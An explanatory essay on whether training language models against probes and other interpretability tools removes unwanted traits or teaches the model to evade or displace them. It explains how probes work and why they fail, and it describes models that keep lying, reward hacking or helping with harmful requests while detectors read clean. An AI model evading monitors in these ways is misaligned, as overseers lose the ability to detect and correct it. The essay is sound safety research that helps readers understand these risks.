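# Does suppressing named misbehaviours in AI models push them into unmonitored internal representations?

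## How a trait is read, penalised and steered inside a language model

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers usually keep a list of traits they want to suppress, such as dishonesty, toxicity or a willingness to help with crimes, and test for them individually. Each trait on the list is a named misbehaviour. Researchers can also find signals inside a model that rise and fall with some of these traits, so developers can train or steer the model against these signals as well as correct what it writes. It is still disputed whether the behaviour then disappears or persists through signals that nobody monitors.

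A developer can train a model against dishonesty by using a detector to score each token the model writes and penalising high scores. After enough training, the penalty may fall to zero because the model has stopped lying, including in tests that played no part in training (removal), or because the detector no longer picks up the lies (evasion). One form of evasion is displacement, in which the model still lies but by a different internal route from the one the developer suppressed. Evasion can also require less change to the model, if the old route still produces the lies but its signal has shifted to where the detector no longer registers it.

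The detector gives the same reading in all these cases, so telling them apart requires other evidence. A developer can distinguish removal from evasion by giving the model new opportunities to lie and counting the lies. A detector that was not used in training helps when lies are hard to recognise from the text. Displacement is harder to establish because it is a causal claim. The developer has to disable the original signal, check that the lying continues, and find another signal that changes the lying when altered.

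*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports experiments close to this case, with harmfulness in place of dishonesty. The researchers penalised models according to the readings of a harmfulness detector that stayed fixed throughout training. Refitting the detector as the model changed gave a different outcome. With the fixed detector, the penalty fell to zero, yet the models kept helping with harmful requests. They scored above 0.40 on StrongREJECT, a scale from 0 to 1 on which higher scores mean more harmful answers. This is evasion by the definitions above, but the score does not show whether displacement was involved.

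### Activations, layers and directions

A model passes text through a stack of layers. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, has 28. At each layer, the model holds a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation, which the next layer modifies and passes on. In Llama-3-8B, the list has 4,096 numbers. Researchers treat these numbers as coordinates, so each activation is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, and look for a direction in that space along which a trait grows stronger or weaker.

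The usual recipe is a subtraction. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, prompt a model to show a trait and then to avoid it, average the activations at one layer over the tokens of each set of replies, and take the difference:

v = (average activation with the trait) − (average activation without it)

The same arithmetic works for whole characters. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three models play 275 roles and generated 1,200 replies per role. They discarded replies in which the model did not take on the role, then averaged the activations for the rest at a middle layer. Between 4 and 19 directions, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variation among roles. But on ordinary chat replies, the directions of this "persona space" explained only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations. The rest probably reflects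 content and syntax.

### What a probe measures

A linear probe is a small classifier that turns an activation h into a single number, z = w·h + b. The weights w form a list as long as h, and the dot product w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. The constant b sets where z crosses zero, and a positive z counts as a sign of the trait.

A two-dimensional example shows how much the probe leaves out. Let w = (2, 1) and b = −3. The activation (2, 1) gives z = 4 + 1 − 3 = 2. The activations (1, 3) and (0, 5) give the same z, because the step from each point to the next is (−1, 2), which is at right angles to w and changes z by 2 × (−1) + 1 × 2 = 0. The probe measures only how far a point lies along w. In Llama-3-8B, that leaves 4,095 dimensions in which an activation can move without changing z.

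Researchers choose w in several ways, and *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes two standard ones. Logistic regression adjusts w and b until the readings best predict the labels on a set of examples. Difference of means uses the subtraction above as a detector. The two methods can give different weights from the same data. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Geometry of Lies* that many directions fit a training set when it has fewer examples than the activation has dimensions.

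The standard measure of a probe is its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen honest reply. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means that the probe ranks every pair backwards. AUROC measures only ranking, so it doesn't depend on the score at which a developer chooses to flag a reply. Al Zami's group tested a probe on lies in which Llama-3.3-70B denied knowing the answers to hazardous questions. The probe ranked those lies well at the model's middle layer but flagged none of them at a threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary answers.

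A high AUROC also doesn't show that the model uses what the probe detects. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that linear probes can read many properties of the input even from networks with random, untrained weights. To show that the model uses a signal, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the model's behaviour changes. In one example from the survey, silencing a single neuron that responds to French text raised prediction loss by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion.

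### Dictionaries of features, and what they omit

A probe can only look for a trait that somebody has named. A sparse autoencoder starts from unlabelled activations and learns a dictionary of directions, which researchers hope will match the features the model itself represents. It approximates each activation as a weighted sum of dictionary entries,

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

where nearly all the weights a are zero for any given token. Training minimises the squared error of this reconstruction, and the method either charges for large weights or limits how many can be active. Dictionaries are long, commonly 32 times the number of dimensions, because of the hypothesis of superposition: networks appear to store more features than they have dimensions by letting the directions overlap.

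Good reconstruction is weak evidence that a dictionary has found the right features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 features they had chosen, packed into 100 dimensions. When some features occurred far more often than others, as happens in real text, all four leading designs reproduced 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features and the best recovered 43%, in each case mostly the frequent ones. If real models resemble this artificial setup, a dictionary would probably miss a misbehaviour that rarely appears in the text used to build it.

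Nobody has the true list of features for a real model, but researchers can measure the part of an activation that a sparse autoencoder fails to reconstruct, which they call dark matter. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels and Smith (2024) predicted about half of this error from the original activation with a simple linear map, so it is not all noise. Larger dictionaries of features reduce the error only up to a point. Shi's survey reports a curve fitted to dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B that levels off with about 19% of the variance unexplained, although that figure extrapolates beyond any dictionary the researchers measured.

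The size of the remainder is also a poor guide to its importance, since a dictionary could reproduce nearly all of an activation and still lack the part that drives a behaviour. In another experiment from the survey, researchers split a model's representation of a concept into a small component, with 6% to 7% of the variance, and everything else. Swapping the small component for that of a second concept brought the second concept into the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped everything else.

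### Four ways to intervene

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. It changes the model's weights, the stored numbers it uses to compute its activations. In the simplest form, the developer supplies good replies for the model to imitate. Under reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a person or a program grades them, and training makes highly graded replies more likely. When the grade depends only on the text, training penalises only outputs, and any internal process that produces acceptable text gets the same grade.

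Penalising a probe's reading makes the model's internal activations a target of training. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* uses a penalty of max(0, 1 + z) per token, so an activation with z = 2 is penalised by 3 and one with z = −1 or lower is not penalised. In the two-dimensional example, the point (2, 1) has a penalty of 3. Moving it to (1, 0), (0, 2) or (−3, 8) would remove the penalty, because all three give z = −1. The penalty specifies which side of a boundary the activation must reach, but not where on that side it ends up. Adding more probes, or probes with curved boundaries, narrows the permitted region. The effect also depends on how the reading is used in training. When it is penalised directly, the training procedure can calculate how each small change in the weights would move z, whereas a reinforcement learning reward is only a score for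 replies the model has already written. Developers can also use readings to label which of two replies the model should prefer.

The researchers add a second term, the KL penalty, to stop the model from reducing the first penalty by becoming incoherent. The KL penalty measures how far the new model's probabilities for each possible next token have drifted from the original model's. If the original gave two words an even chance and the new model gives them 90% and 10%, the penalty is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. If the two models agree, it is zero. The researchers apply this term only to harmless exchanges, where it restrains what the model writes but does not directly limit how the underlying activations change.

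Steering edits the activations directly, without grading. While the model is generating, the developer can subtract a trait's direction from the activations without changing the weights. Activation capping, a gentler variant from Lu and colleagues, intervenes only when the activation along one direction leaves its normal range. During training, the developer instead adds the unwanted direction while fine-tuning the model on data that would teach the trait, then removes it afterwards. Because the added direction already supplies the trait, the weights need to change less to produce it.

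Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested steering during training and steering in use on three models. Fine-tuning on data full of sycophancy or hallucination raised the traits to between 89% and 100% on their scale. With the strongest steering during training, sycophancy was still 28% to 76%, depending on the model, and hallucination 70% to 95%. Steering in use brought both traits below 6%, but in one case it made the text much less coherent. The two sets of figures are not a fair comparison, because the team applied steering in use to the original models, which already showed little of either trait. Each figure also comes from a single run.

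### Why a named direction is an estimate

Every intervention on a probe or a direction assumes that the direction labelled "hallucination" or "dishonesty" captures that trait and little else. Tang's results give some reason to doubt this. On Qwen2.5-7B, steering against hallucination during training cut the success rate of harmful requests from 72% to 4%, while hallucination only fell to 77%. This may be partly because the hallucination data had damaged the model's tendency to refuse and the steering undid the damage. Even so, the steering reduced the success rate of harmful requests more than it reduced hallucination.

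A trait's direction also depends on the persona the model is playing when researchers extract it. Training for public release gives a model a default persona, the helpful assistant, but Lu's group found that the model drifts from it in some conversations, notably those with emotionally distressed users or about the model's own nature. Most trait directions are extracted from the default assistant. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* extracted the directions again under other personas and found that the same trait was encoded differently, and that how well probes and steering worked varied accordingly.

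This can severely impair lie detection. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight published probes on models playing flat-earthers, medieval physicians and other characters with false beliefs. Most probes appeared to work when the true answers came from the default assistant and the false ones from the character. When both kinds of answer were given under the character's instructions, so that the instructions no longer distinguished true from false, one probe's AUROC fell from 0.862 to 0.438 and another's from 0.901 to 0.328, both worse than chance.

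Part of the problem was that the probes had learned to detect whether a reply followed instructions. In one test, the instructions asked for an answer in square brackets, and the researchers compared a correct sum in round brackets with a wrong one in square brackets. All but one of the probes ranked the wrong answers as more truthful, and the exception tended to give reversed scores elsewhere. Al Zami and colleagues found a related fault in directions built from honest and deceptive role-play. On lies about what the model knew, these directions mostly tracked the wording of the reply.

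Better training data can fix much of this. Von Klinski's team trained a new probe on examples in which obeying the instructions meant giving the wrong answer, and it scored 0.976 under the shared instructions. Some representations also carry over between personas. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on the default assistant's choices between tasks. The probe also predicted other personas' choices and could be used to steer them, even for an evil persona with roughly opposite tastes. A direction found in one persona may therefore work in another, but researchers have to test that for each trait.

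Failing to find a direction for a trait doesn't prove that the model lacks one. When Zeng and colleagues tried to extract an "evil" direction from the open model gpt-oss-20b, the model refused to write the examples they needed, and the standard method found nothing. A direction taken from a fine-tuned variant worked in the original model. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) therefore treats such vectors as a summary of the representation, not a full account of the mechanism. Comparisons before and after training are also uncertain, because a refitted probe may differ from the old one due to a change in either the model or the fit. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) recommends scoring one unchanged direction across all conditions, alongside the refitted probes, before attributing a difference between them to a change in the model.

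## The case that training against a detector teaches evasion

The argument that a model will learn to evade its detector predates the experiments described so far. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made it in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence would kill everyone. He wrote that training against a detector of "unaligned thoughts" partly favours better thoughts and partly favours bad thoughts that are harder to detect. He then made the point more generally: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability."

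Removing the misbehaviour and evading the detector both bring the penalty to zero, so training favours any change that leads to either. Yudkowsky doesn't say how much of the pressure goes each way. He is pessimistic because, as he argues elsewhere on his list, developers can only score what they can observe, so they have no general way to give a model a chosen inner property or verify that it is there. He also expects training against dangerous plans in small test settings to produce local patches, which would fail in a far more capable system.

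*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) recommends more openness to training on measurable stand-ins for good behaviour, but accepts that such training partly optimises for hidden misbehaviour.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz turned the worry into a rule in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025). A model produces an output X by some method M, and researchers use a technique T to examine M. Mowshowitz's rule is to train only on X, never on M or T. Researchers rely on T to detect misbehaviour, and he expects that training on it would quickly destroy their ability to do so where they need it most. His claim is stronger than Yudkowsky's because it predicts that evasion will succeed, and soon. Mowshowitz also expects little help from a monitor that changes along with the model. He thinks developers will be tempted anyway, because training on M or T makes a model look better at once and much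 of the later harm falls on other people.

Researchers have reported that when training penalises a model for mentioning misconduct in its written reasoning, the model can stop mentioning the misconduct but continue it. Assessing those experiments is outside the scope here, which is limited to internal activations.

*Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (2025) applies the same concern to probes, citing Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. The paper treats the possibility that training could make the probe unreliable as a risk to test, while Mowshowitz considers it a reason not to attempt such training.

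### Four premises

For training against a detector to produce evasion, four things have to be true:

1. The behaviour still pays.
2. The model has another route to it, which may be a different internal process or the old process with its signal shifted.
3. Training can find that route.
4. The detector does not register it.

All four are at least partly empirical, and they may hold for one trait or training method and fail for another.

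In *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023), Nate Soares, also of MIRI, argues that deception would remain useful to a model and that the model would have more than one way to deceive. He says deceptiveness is not a simple property of thoughts. If deceiving its developers would advance a model's objectives, that is a fact about the world, and good general problem-solvers tend to exploit such facts. Even if developers trained away every thought that looks deceptive, the model could still combine harmless-looking steps into a deception. Soares illustrates this with an invented story about an early AGI, and his argument is a prediction about capable systems with their own objectives, not a measurement of current models.

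Whether training favours a behaviour also depends on how well the alternatives score. Suppose a coding task gives 10 points for cheating and 7 for an honest solution, and the developer deducts 10 whenever a detector flags the cheating. If the detector flags 90% of cheating, cheating earns 1 point on average, less than the honest solution. If the model finds a way of cheating that the detector flags only 10% of the time, the average rises to 9, more than the honest solution. But if the honest solution were worth 9.5 points, it would still score higher than this harder-to-detect cheating.

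A behaviour can also survive without being rewarded. In the fixed-probe experiment on harmful requests, neither the probe penalty nor the KL penalty rewarded harmful answers, yet the models kept giving them. Training lowered the probe's reading without putting enough pressure on the answers to change them. The premise that the behaviour is rewarded is therefore stricter than necessary. It may be enough that nothing else in training removes the behaviour.

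A linear probe leaves most of the activation space unmonitored, but the model may not be able to lie using every activation the probe doesn't flag. Some of those activations may produce nonsense or an honest answer, and only experiments can show which do. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who accepts both Yudkowsky's argument and Mowshowitz's rule for language models, describes one exception in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026). He argues that researchers could safely train against their interpretability tools if they understood a model well enough to detect bad thoughts wherever they occurred, though he considers this unlikely.

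People who accept the argument disagree about how easily training finds a way to evade the detector. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* (2026) uses the example of reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. This behaviour probably involves processes all over the model, while a probe reads a single direction in its representations. Training uses gradient descent, which makes many small changes to the weights, each chosen to reduce the penalty as much as possible. Rotating one representation a little is much easier than rebuilding large parts of the model, so the probe's reading falls and the reward hacking continues.

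The formula for the penalty supports part of this. While the penalty max(0, 1 + z) is above zero, its derivative with respect to the activation is w, the probe's weights. In the earlier two-dimensional example, where w = (2, 1) and b = −3, the penalty pushes the point (2, 1) back along w to (0.8, 0.4), where z = 1.6 + 0.4 − 3 = −1 and the penalty is zero. This calculation doesn't depend on what the model goes on to write. The penalty removes the behaviour only if the changes that lower the probe's reading also disrupt the behaviour, which is more likely when the model uses the direction the probe reads.

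Mowshowitz expects the opposite order. He thinks it is harder for a model to learn to fool a monitor than to learn to behave well, so a little pressure makes it behave and much more pressure teaches it to cheat undetected. He was discussing written reasoning, where the monitor supplies only a score. If he is right, a short training run could produce real improvement that a longer one would undo.

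Byrnes's post explains how a score alone can still lead to evasion. He defends research on a design modelled on the human brain, in which rewards change a system's goals but do not directly change the beliefs that the detector reads. Suppose such a system already has two deceptive plans, and the detector catches only one. If the system tried the undetected plan by chance, the reward would make that plan more common, and a half-formed version that earned some reward could gradually develop into it. Byrnes still thinks this design is less obviously doomed than training a language model against a probe, because an undetected plan would have to arise some other way before the reward could strengthen it.

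### Why a detector has to stay out of training

The dispute over this technique resumed in February 2026, after the interpretability company Goodfire published *Intentional Design*, which set out the company's plans to use interpretability to shape what models learn. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, defended research in the area in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026). Several replies argued that developers need to keep interpretability tools out of training so that they can use them as a held-out test.

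One reply argues that developers eventually run out of places to check. If they train on a model's behaviour, they can check its written reasoning for signs that the improvement is false. If they distrust the reasoning, they can check the activations that produce it. If they train on the activations and the bad behaviour seems to disappear, they have nothing earlier to check, and one obvious explanation is that the activations now hide it. The argument holds even if evasion is unlikely, because once developers have trained on every detector they have, they can't tell from a clean reading whether the behaviour has gone.

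Matt MacDermott illustrates the difference with a numerical example in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (2025). Suppose 10 in every 100 training attempts produce an aligned model, one whose aims match its developers' intentions. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If developers run the test only after training, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned models pass, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned.

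Now suppose that developers penalise failure on the test during training, and that a tiny change to the weights can turn any failing model into a passing one. Nearly every model will pass, and a model that passes will have only the original 10% chance of being aligned. An aligned model was previously nine times as likely to pass as a misaligned one, but now both are about equally likely to pass, so the result doesn't help distinguish them. MacDermott acknowledges that the 10% is a judgement about what training would do, while the 50% follows from his assumptions by Bayes' rule.

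In his everyday comparison, two people each want to give £1 million to a French speaker. Alice stops strangers and asks them to translate a sentence, and the first who can do it does speak French. Bob announces the sentence and the prize on a poster, and the first passer-by looks up the translation. Both use the same test, but Bob has given people a reason and an opportunity to pass it without knowing French.

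Holding the test back is expensive because, on MacDermott's numbers, only 18 models in 100 pass, so developers would need between five and six complete training runs, on average, to get one that does. The approach also works only if the test is reasonably good and some attempts produce aligned models. If only 1% of attempts did, and aligned models were only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a model that passed would have just a 2% chance of being aligned. A commenter on the post added that different training methods may well succeed or fail together, in which case trying another one would help less than the calculation suggests.

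A second held-out test would help if it made different mistakes. If it were as accurate as the first and its errors were independent, about 8 aligned models and 1 misaligned model from the original 100 would pass both, and the chance that a passing model is aligned would rise to 90%. If both tests missed the same misaligned models, the chance would stay at 50%. This is why *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* (2026) replaces Mowshowitz's ban with a narrower rule that lets developers train on a model's internals if they keep other measures, uncorrelated with the ones they train on, for validation.

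It is hard to check whether two detectors' failures are correlated. They may have the same blind spots from the start, or they may work well separately until developers train against one of them, and then both fail. Good results before training would reveal only the shared blind spots. Nanda replied that internals offer many different kinds of detector, and that breaking one need not break the rest.

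Developers can also train against a held-out measure without meaning to. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, warns in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that this can leave developers badly misled by their own evaluations. (CoT stands for chain of thought, a model's written reasoning.) The person who set out the held-out argument in reply to Nanda also worried about deliberate use. They thought companies would probably adopt a method that seemed to solve reward hacking unless somebody had already shown that it taught models to hide, and that the burden of proof should fall on the companies.

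### Selection without a penalty

Keeping a detector's score out of the training objective does not remove all the pressure to evade it. Mowshowitz quotes a fable by the researcher Davidad in which Frog puts a model's written reasoning in a box that gradients cannot enter. "But there is still selection pressure," Toad replies. If a developer changes anything about training because of what a detector finds, those findings help shape the next model.

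Selective repair is the clearest case. Suppose a set of coding exercises contains 100 flaws that let a model score without solving the problem, and a monitor catches the model exploiting 60 of them. The developer repairs those 60. This is an improvement because the model has fewer ways to cheat, but the monitor misses cheating that exploits the other 40. Further training can then reward only undetected cheating, so the model may cheat less than before and still get better at cheating undetected. Mowshowitz cited no evidence that this had yet happened in practice.

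*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique?* (2025) compares repeated correction to natural selection. It imagines a robot that monitors the amygdala, which the post treats as the brain's source of anger, and removes the angriest half of humanity whenever the population passes one million. People become calmer for a while, but over many generations evolution produces anger in a brain region the robot does not monitor, which is an example of displacement. If the robot acted only once and evolution then stopped, people would be less angry. The post therefore suggests training against interpretability tools only at the end, with no further capabilities training, and evaluating the earlier version of the model.

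Training against a probe, however, is quite different from a single cull, because even one fine-tuning run consists of many small updates, each responding to the probe's latest reading, which gives the model many chances to adapt. MacDermott's procedure of testing finished models and discarding those that fail is closer to a single cull. It is safest when each attempt is independent of the last, but developers usually learn from failed attempts and then begin to favour methods that happen to pass the test. MacDermott accepts this, but argues that overfitting to a held-out test is a much smaller problem in machine learning than overfitting to the training objective. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy?*, a response to his post, objects to dividing training from testing so sharply. Ordinary training objectives already contain many rough measures of alignment, so developers have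 to decide which ones to train on and which to keep in reserve.

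## The case that training on a model's internals can remove the behaviour

Nanda begins his defence by observing that ordinary training objectives are rough measures too. Developers can't specify good behaviour exactly, so they train the model to score well on a measurable stand-in, or proxy. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* points out that in much current alignment training, the proxy is whether a reply looks good to a human or AI judge. A model can learn to satisfy that judge without behaving well, just as it can learn to satisfy a probe. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda says that by convention developers train on behaviour, avoid training on written reasoning and mostly ignore internals. He sees no fundamental reason to forbid training on internals. Whether they are a worse target than outputs is an empirical question, and in February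 2026 he thought nobody knew the answer.

For some purposes, internals could be a better training target than outputs. Two models may give the same honest answer, one of them only because it has noticed that it is being tested, and a judge who sees only the text will grade them equally. Nanda hopes that internals could show whether a model acted for the right reasons. His argument doesn't refute the case for a held-out detector, since a developer who thinks outputs and internals are equally good targets could still want to keep one out of training.

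### The path of least resistance

Nanda accepts that any penalty or edit during training creates pressure to get around it. But gradient descent usually takes the easiest route to a better score, which may not be defeating the intervention. If the model can't do the task well any other way, the intervention has to withstand the full pressure of training. If the model can also do well by behaving acceptably, the intervention only has to be harder to defeat than the acceptable behaviour is to learn, which Nanda calls "a much lower bar".

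Nanda expects the lower bar to apply to emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, starts to misbehave broadly. A model can fit those examples by writing insecure code and otherwise staying the same, or by becoming malicious in general. Suppose the narrow change takes 300 training steps and the broad one takes 200, so the model normally learns the broad one. Even an imperfect block on an internal direction for malice could reverse this. If getting around the block takes another 150 steps, the broad change takes 350, and the model learns the narrow one first. Once it fits the examples well, further training does little to push it towards the broad change. Nanda says that concept ablation fine-tuning, which removes chosen directions during training, somewhat worked in this way.

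Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, the essay that restarted the dispute, describes a case where training on internals fails to remove the behaviour. A model trained on sums worked out in pirate-speak gets better at arithmetic but also starts to talk like a pirate. A developer who wants only the arithmetic might delete the part of each gradient that points along the pirate directions. But the model can't predict pirate text well without learning to produce it, so training has no acceptable alternative to find. The essay reports, without figures, that the model learns pirate-speak despite the deletion. In a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, Goodfire's chief scientist Tom McGrath explained that components supporting pirate-speak exist throughout the model. When a developer blocks the gradient partway through, training uses later components,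 which would displace the behaviour rather than remove it.

Developers can sometimes create an acceptable alternative where none existed. McGrath's example is inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt tells the model that it may exploit flaws in the grading. A model that then exploits one is following instructions, so training is less likely to teach it to cheat habitually. He sees a weakness in using the same instruction for every example, including those that teach a different unwanted lesson.

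### Goodfire's intentional design

McGrath's rule is not to fight backpropagation, the calculation that works out how each weight should change. Instead, Goodfire wants to see what each training example would teach a model and choose which lessons to keep, a process it calls intentional design. For the pirate text, the company used a sparse autoencoder to break down the gradient g. It gave each dictionary entry dᵢ, with weight aᵢ, a score:

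scoreᵢ = average over tokens of aᵢ(dᵢ · g)

Suppose that in two dimensions the arithmetic feature is (1, 0), the pirate feature is (0, 1), both have a weight of 2, and the gradient is (3, 4). The scores are 6 and 8, so the example would affect pirate-speak more than arithmetic. In the real case the list also included encouraging language and phrases beginning with "So". Goodfire imagines a language model reading such lists during training and using a written set of principles to decide what the model being trained should learn.

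The pirate example shows that deleting the rejected parts of the gradient fails, so the proposal needs another way to act on the choice. The essay says that suitable algorithms exist and names published methods that inspired them, but doesn't describe Goodfire's own. The choice is also limited to features in the dictionary, so if the dictionary has no feature for a rare misbehaviour, nobody can reject the change that teaches it.

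Goodfire's first demonstration, *Features as Rewards* (2026), used a simpler method to reduce hallucinations. The team had Gemini 2.5 check factual claims by searching the web, then trained a probe to predict Gemini's verdicts from a model's activations. The probe replaced a grader that would have cost hundreds of thousands of dollars to run throughout training. During reinforcement learning, the team ran the model's replies through a frozen copy of the original model and applied the probe to the copy's activations. They also used the probe's scores to reward the model for retracting or correcting false claims.

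Because the copy never changes, the trained model gains nothing by shifting its own activations unless the text changes too. This rules out the easiest form of evasion, and the model would instead have to write falsehoods that the copy represents as true. The method grades outputs, using a second model's internals as the grader. Its success is therefore only weak evidence about penalties on a model's own activations, where the model does benefit from shifting them.

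According to McGrath, the team never saw the model subvert the probe over billions of tokens of training. When training went on too long, the model became incoherent before it showed any subversion, and the team stopped. The probe could also still detect hallucinations in the trained model's activations. Gemini with web search provided a further check, though the probe was trained on Gemini's judgements and might share its mistakes. Much of the reduction in hallucinations came from interrupting the model as it wrote and prompting it to check itself, so the rewards account for only part of the total. McGrath concluded only that, in this case, changing the behaviour was easier for the model than evading the probe.

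Goodfire has a commercial interest in the answer. It raised $150 million in early 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion, and its contracts start at seven figures. It also sells a research platform, Silico, for $1,000 per user per month, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*. McGrath said the company withholds some of its work on intentional design for commercial and safety reasons, so outsiders cannot check its claim that other methods have also resisted evasion. Dan Balsam, the chief technology officer, points out that Goodfire also sells monitoring, so making models unreadable would damage its own business.

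Despite the essay's ambitious goals for the technique, McGrath said that developers should not yet use it on frontier models, and Balsam would not recommend it for making a model less deceptive. Goodfire suggests using tools that need little compute, such as sparse autoencoders, in training and reserving compute-intensive ones for the final audit, so that the audit remains an independent check. The compute-intensive tools include activation oracles, which are language models that answer questions about another model's activations. The essay acknowledges that there is a limit to how different tools can be when they share assumptions about how models store information.

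### How the reading reaches the model

Supporters of this research generally regard calculating gradients through the probe as the riskiest option, and *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* explains why using the probe's output as a reward could work better. Suppose a model makes 32 attempts at a task, and an accurate probe flags 16 for reward hacking. Nearly all of the other 16, which are rewarded, will be honest because the probe rarely misses reward hacking. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever distinguishes the rewarded attempts, which in this case is mostly honesty.

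This advantage may not last if undetected cheating scores higher than honesty. Suppose there are 50 honest attempts for every undetected cheat, detected cheats score zero, and each round of training multiplies the frequency of each behaviour by its score. If honesty and undetected cheating score the same, the ratio stays at 50 to 1. But if undetected cheating scores 10 and honesty 7, as in the earlier coding example, undetected cheating becomes more common than honesty after 11 rounds, so an accurate probe delays that outcome without preventing it.

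The post concedes that its reasoning would probably fail against a superintelligence that was actively working out how to subvert the probe. In the comments, its author favoured training on internals early, when the model is less capable and good values might stick. That conflicts with the proposal to do it only at the end.

A commenter on Nanda's post thought that using the probe's score as a reward could be worse than calculating gradients through it, because gradients would probably teach the model to evade only that probe, while a reward might teach it to evade other probes too. Nanda was unsure how easily a model would break a probe this way. The discussion then turned to reward models, the networks that grade replies in ordinary reinforcement learning. Some of these are essentially linear probes on the last layer of a language model, and developers have used them without obvious serious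 harm to interpretability. But a reward model, like Goodfire's probe, normally reads a separate network, so this precedent is weak evidence about a probe attached to the model being trained.

Byrnes defends a brain-like design in which rewards change goals but not beliefs. This design would separate the detector from the training more completely. His example in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* is human compassion. People feel distress just from believing that a distant friend is suffering, so he infers that the brain's reward system can respond to a belief. Language models don't keep beliefs and desires apart as brains do. One commenter suggested gradient routing, which confines updates to chosen weights, but didn't know whether a language model has separate weights for its desires.

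Another commenter suggested that compassion survives because people need accurate beliefs about each other for many other purposes. Byrnes replied that this need would keep the beliefs accurate but wouldn't keep them visible to the detector. He also doesn't think human compassion is very robust.

### Whether to refit the probe

A frozen probe goes out of date if the model's representations move, so a developer might refit it every 100 steps. Nanda thinks refitting would probably make the training more effective, but it worries him more than using a frozen probe. Each refit finds the trait's new location and training then penalises it there, which puts pressure on "the property of being probeable". He predicts that repeated refitting will eventually leave a model that no probe of that kind can read. If the training used a frozen probe instead, he expects that researchers could probably fit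 a new one that works afterwards.

One reply to Nanda distinguishes three outcomes of training against a probe. The model may change its behaviour without moving its representations, move them to where a new probe can still read them, or move them to where no probe of that kind can. The commenter argues that a model that has moved its representations once will probably move them again, but that this doesn't make the third outcome more likely. If the first move left the trait readable, the next one probably will too. On this view, a developer who was willing to risk training against the first probe has no new reason not to train against the second. Nanda answers that the risk accumulates because each round adds pressure.

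A commenter on Byrnes's post goes further and proposes recalculating the probe continuously, with training accounting for how each change in the model would change the probe. Suppose the average activation is (0, 0) for honest examples and (2, 1) for lies. The probe is the difference of means, (2, 1), so a lie at (2, 1) gives a reading of 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5. If the lies move to (−1, 2), a frozen probe reads 2 × (−1) + 1 × 2 = 0, but a recalculated probe becomes (−1, 2) and still reads (−1) × (−1) + 2 × 2 = 5. Because the move doesn't lower the recalculated probe's reading, the commenter expects training to favour a real change in behaviour.

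The commenter acknowledges that the model could still encode lies in a way no linear probe can read. If half the lies were at (2, 1) and half at (−2, −1), their average would be (0, 0), the same as for honest examples, so the difference of means would be zero even though every lie was still distinct from every honest reply. Nanda in effect predicts that sustained pressure will push models towards such arrangements. The commenter doubts this because the model would have to develop a more complicated internal structure from scratch, and the gradient would provide little guidance.

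Nanda therefore expects that if a model is trained against a probe that is refitted during training, a new probe fitted afterwards will fail more often than if the training probe had been frozen. Advocates of refitting expect that the new probe will still detect the trait or that the behaviour will be gone. Experiments that compare fixed and refitted probes, like the one on harmful requests, can test this.

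### Whether there is an audit to protect

The case for keeping interpretability out of training depends on it working as an audit, which Nanda thinks is unsettled. He wrote that he didn't trust any existing lie detector. Anthropic had only recently begun to mention interpretability in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, and he considered those uses experimental and didn't think Anthropic's conclusions relied on them. He hopes the tools will become reliable enough to matter, but he doesn't want developers to give up a promising training method for the sake of an audit that may never work.

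He also expects the damage to depend on what the training is for. Training on internals to make a model write tidier code or adapt to a user's culture seems fairly harmless to him. Training against reward hacking is riskier because it might make deception in general harder to detect.

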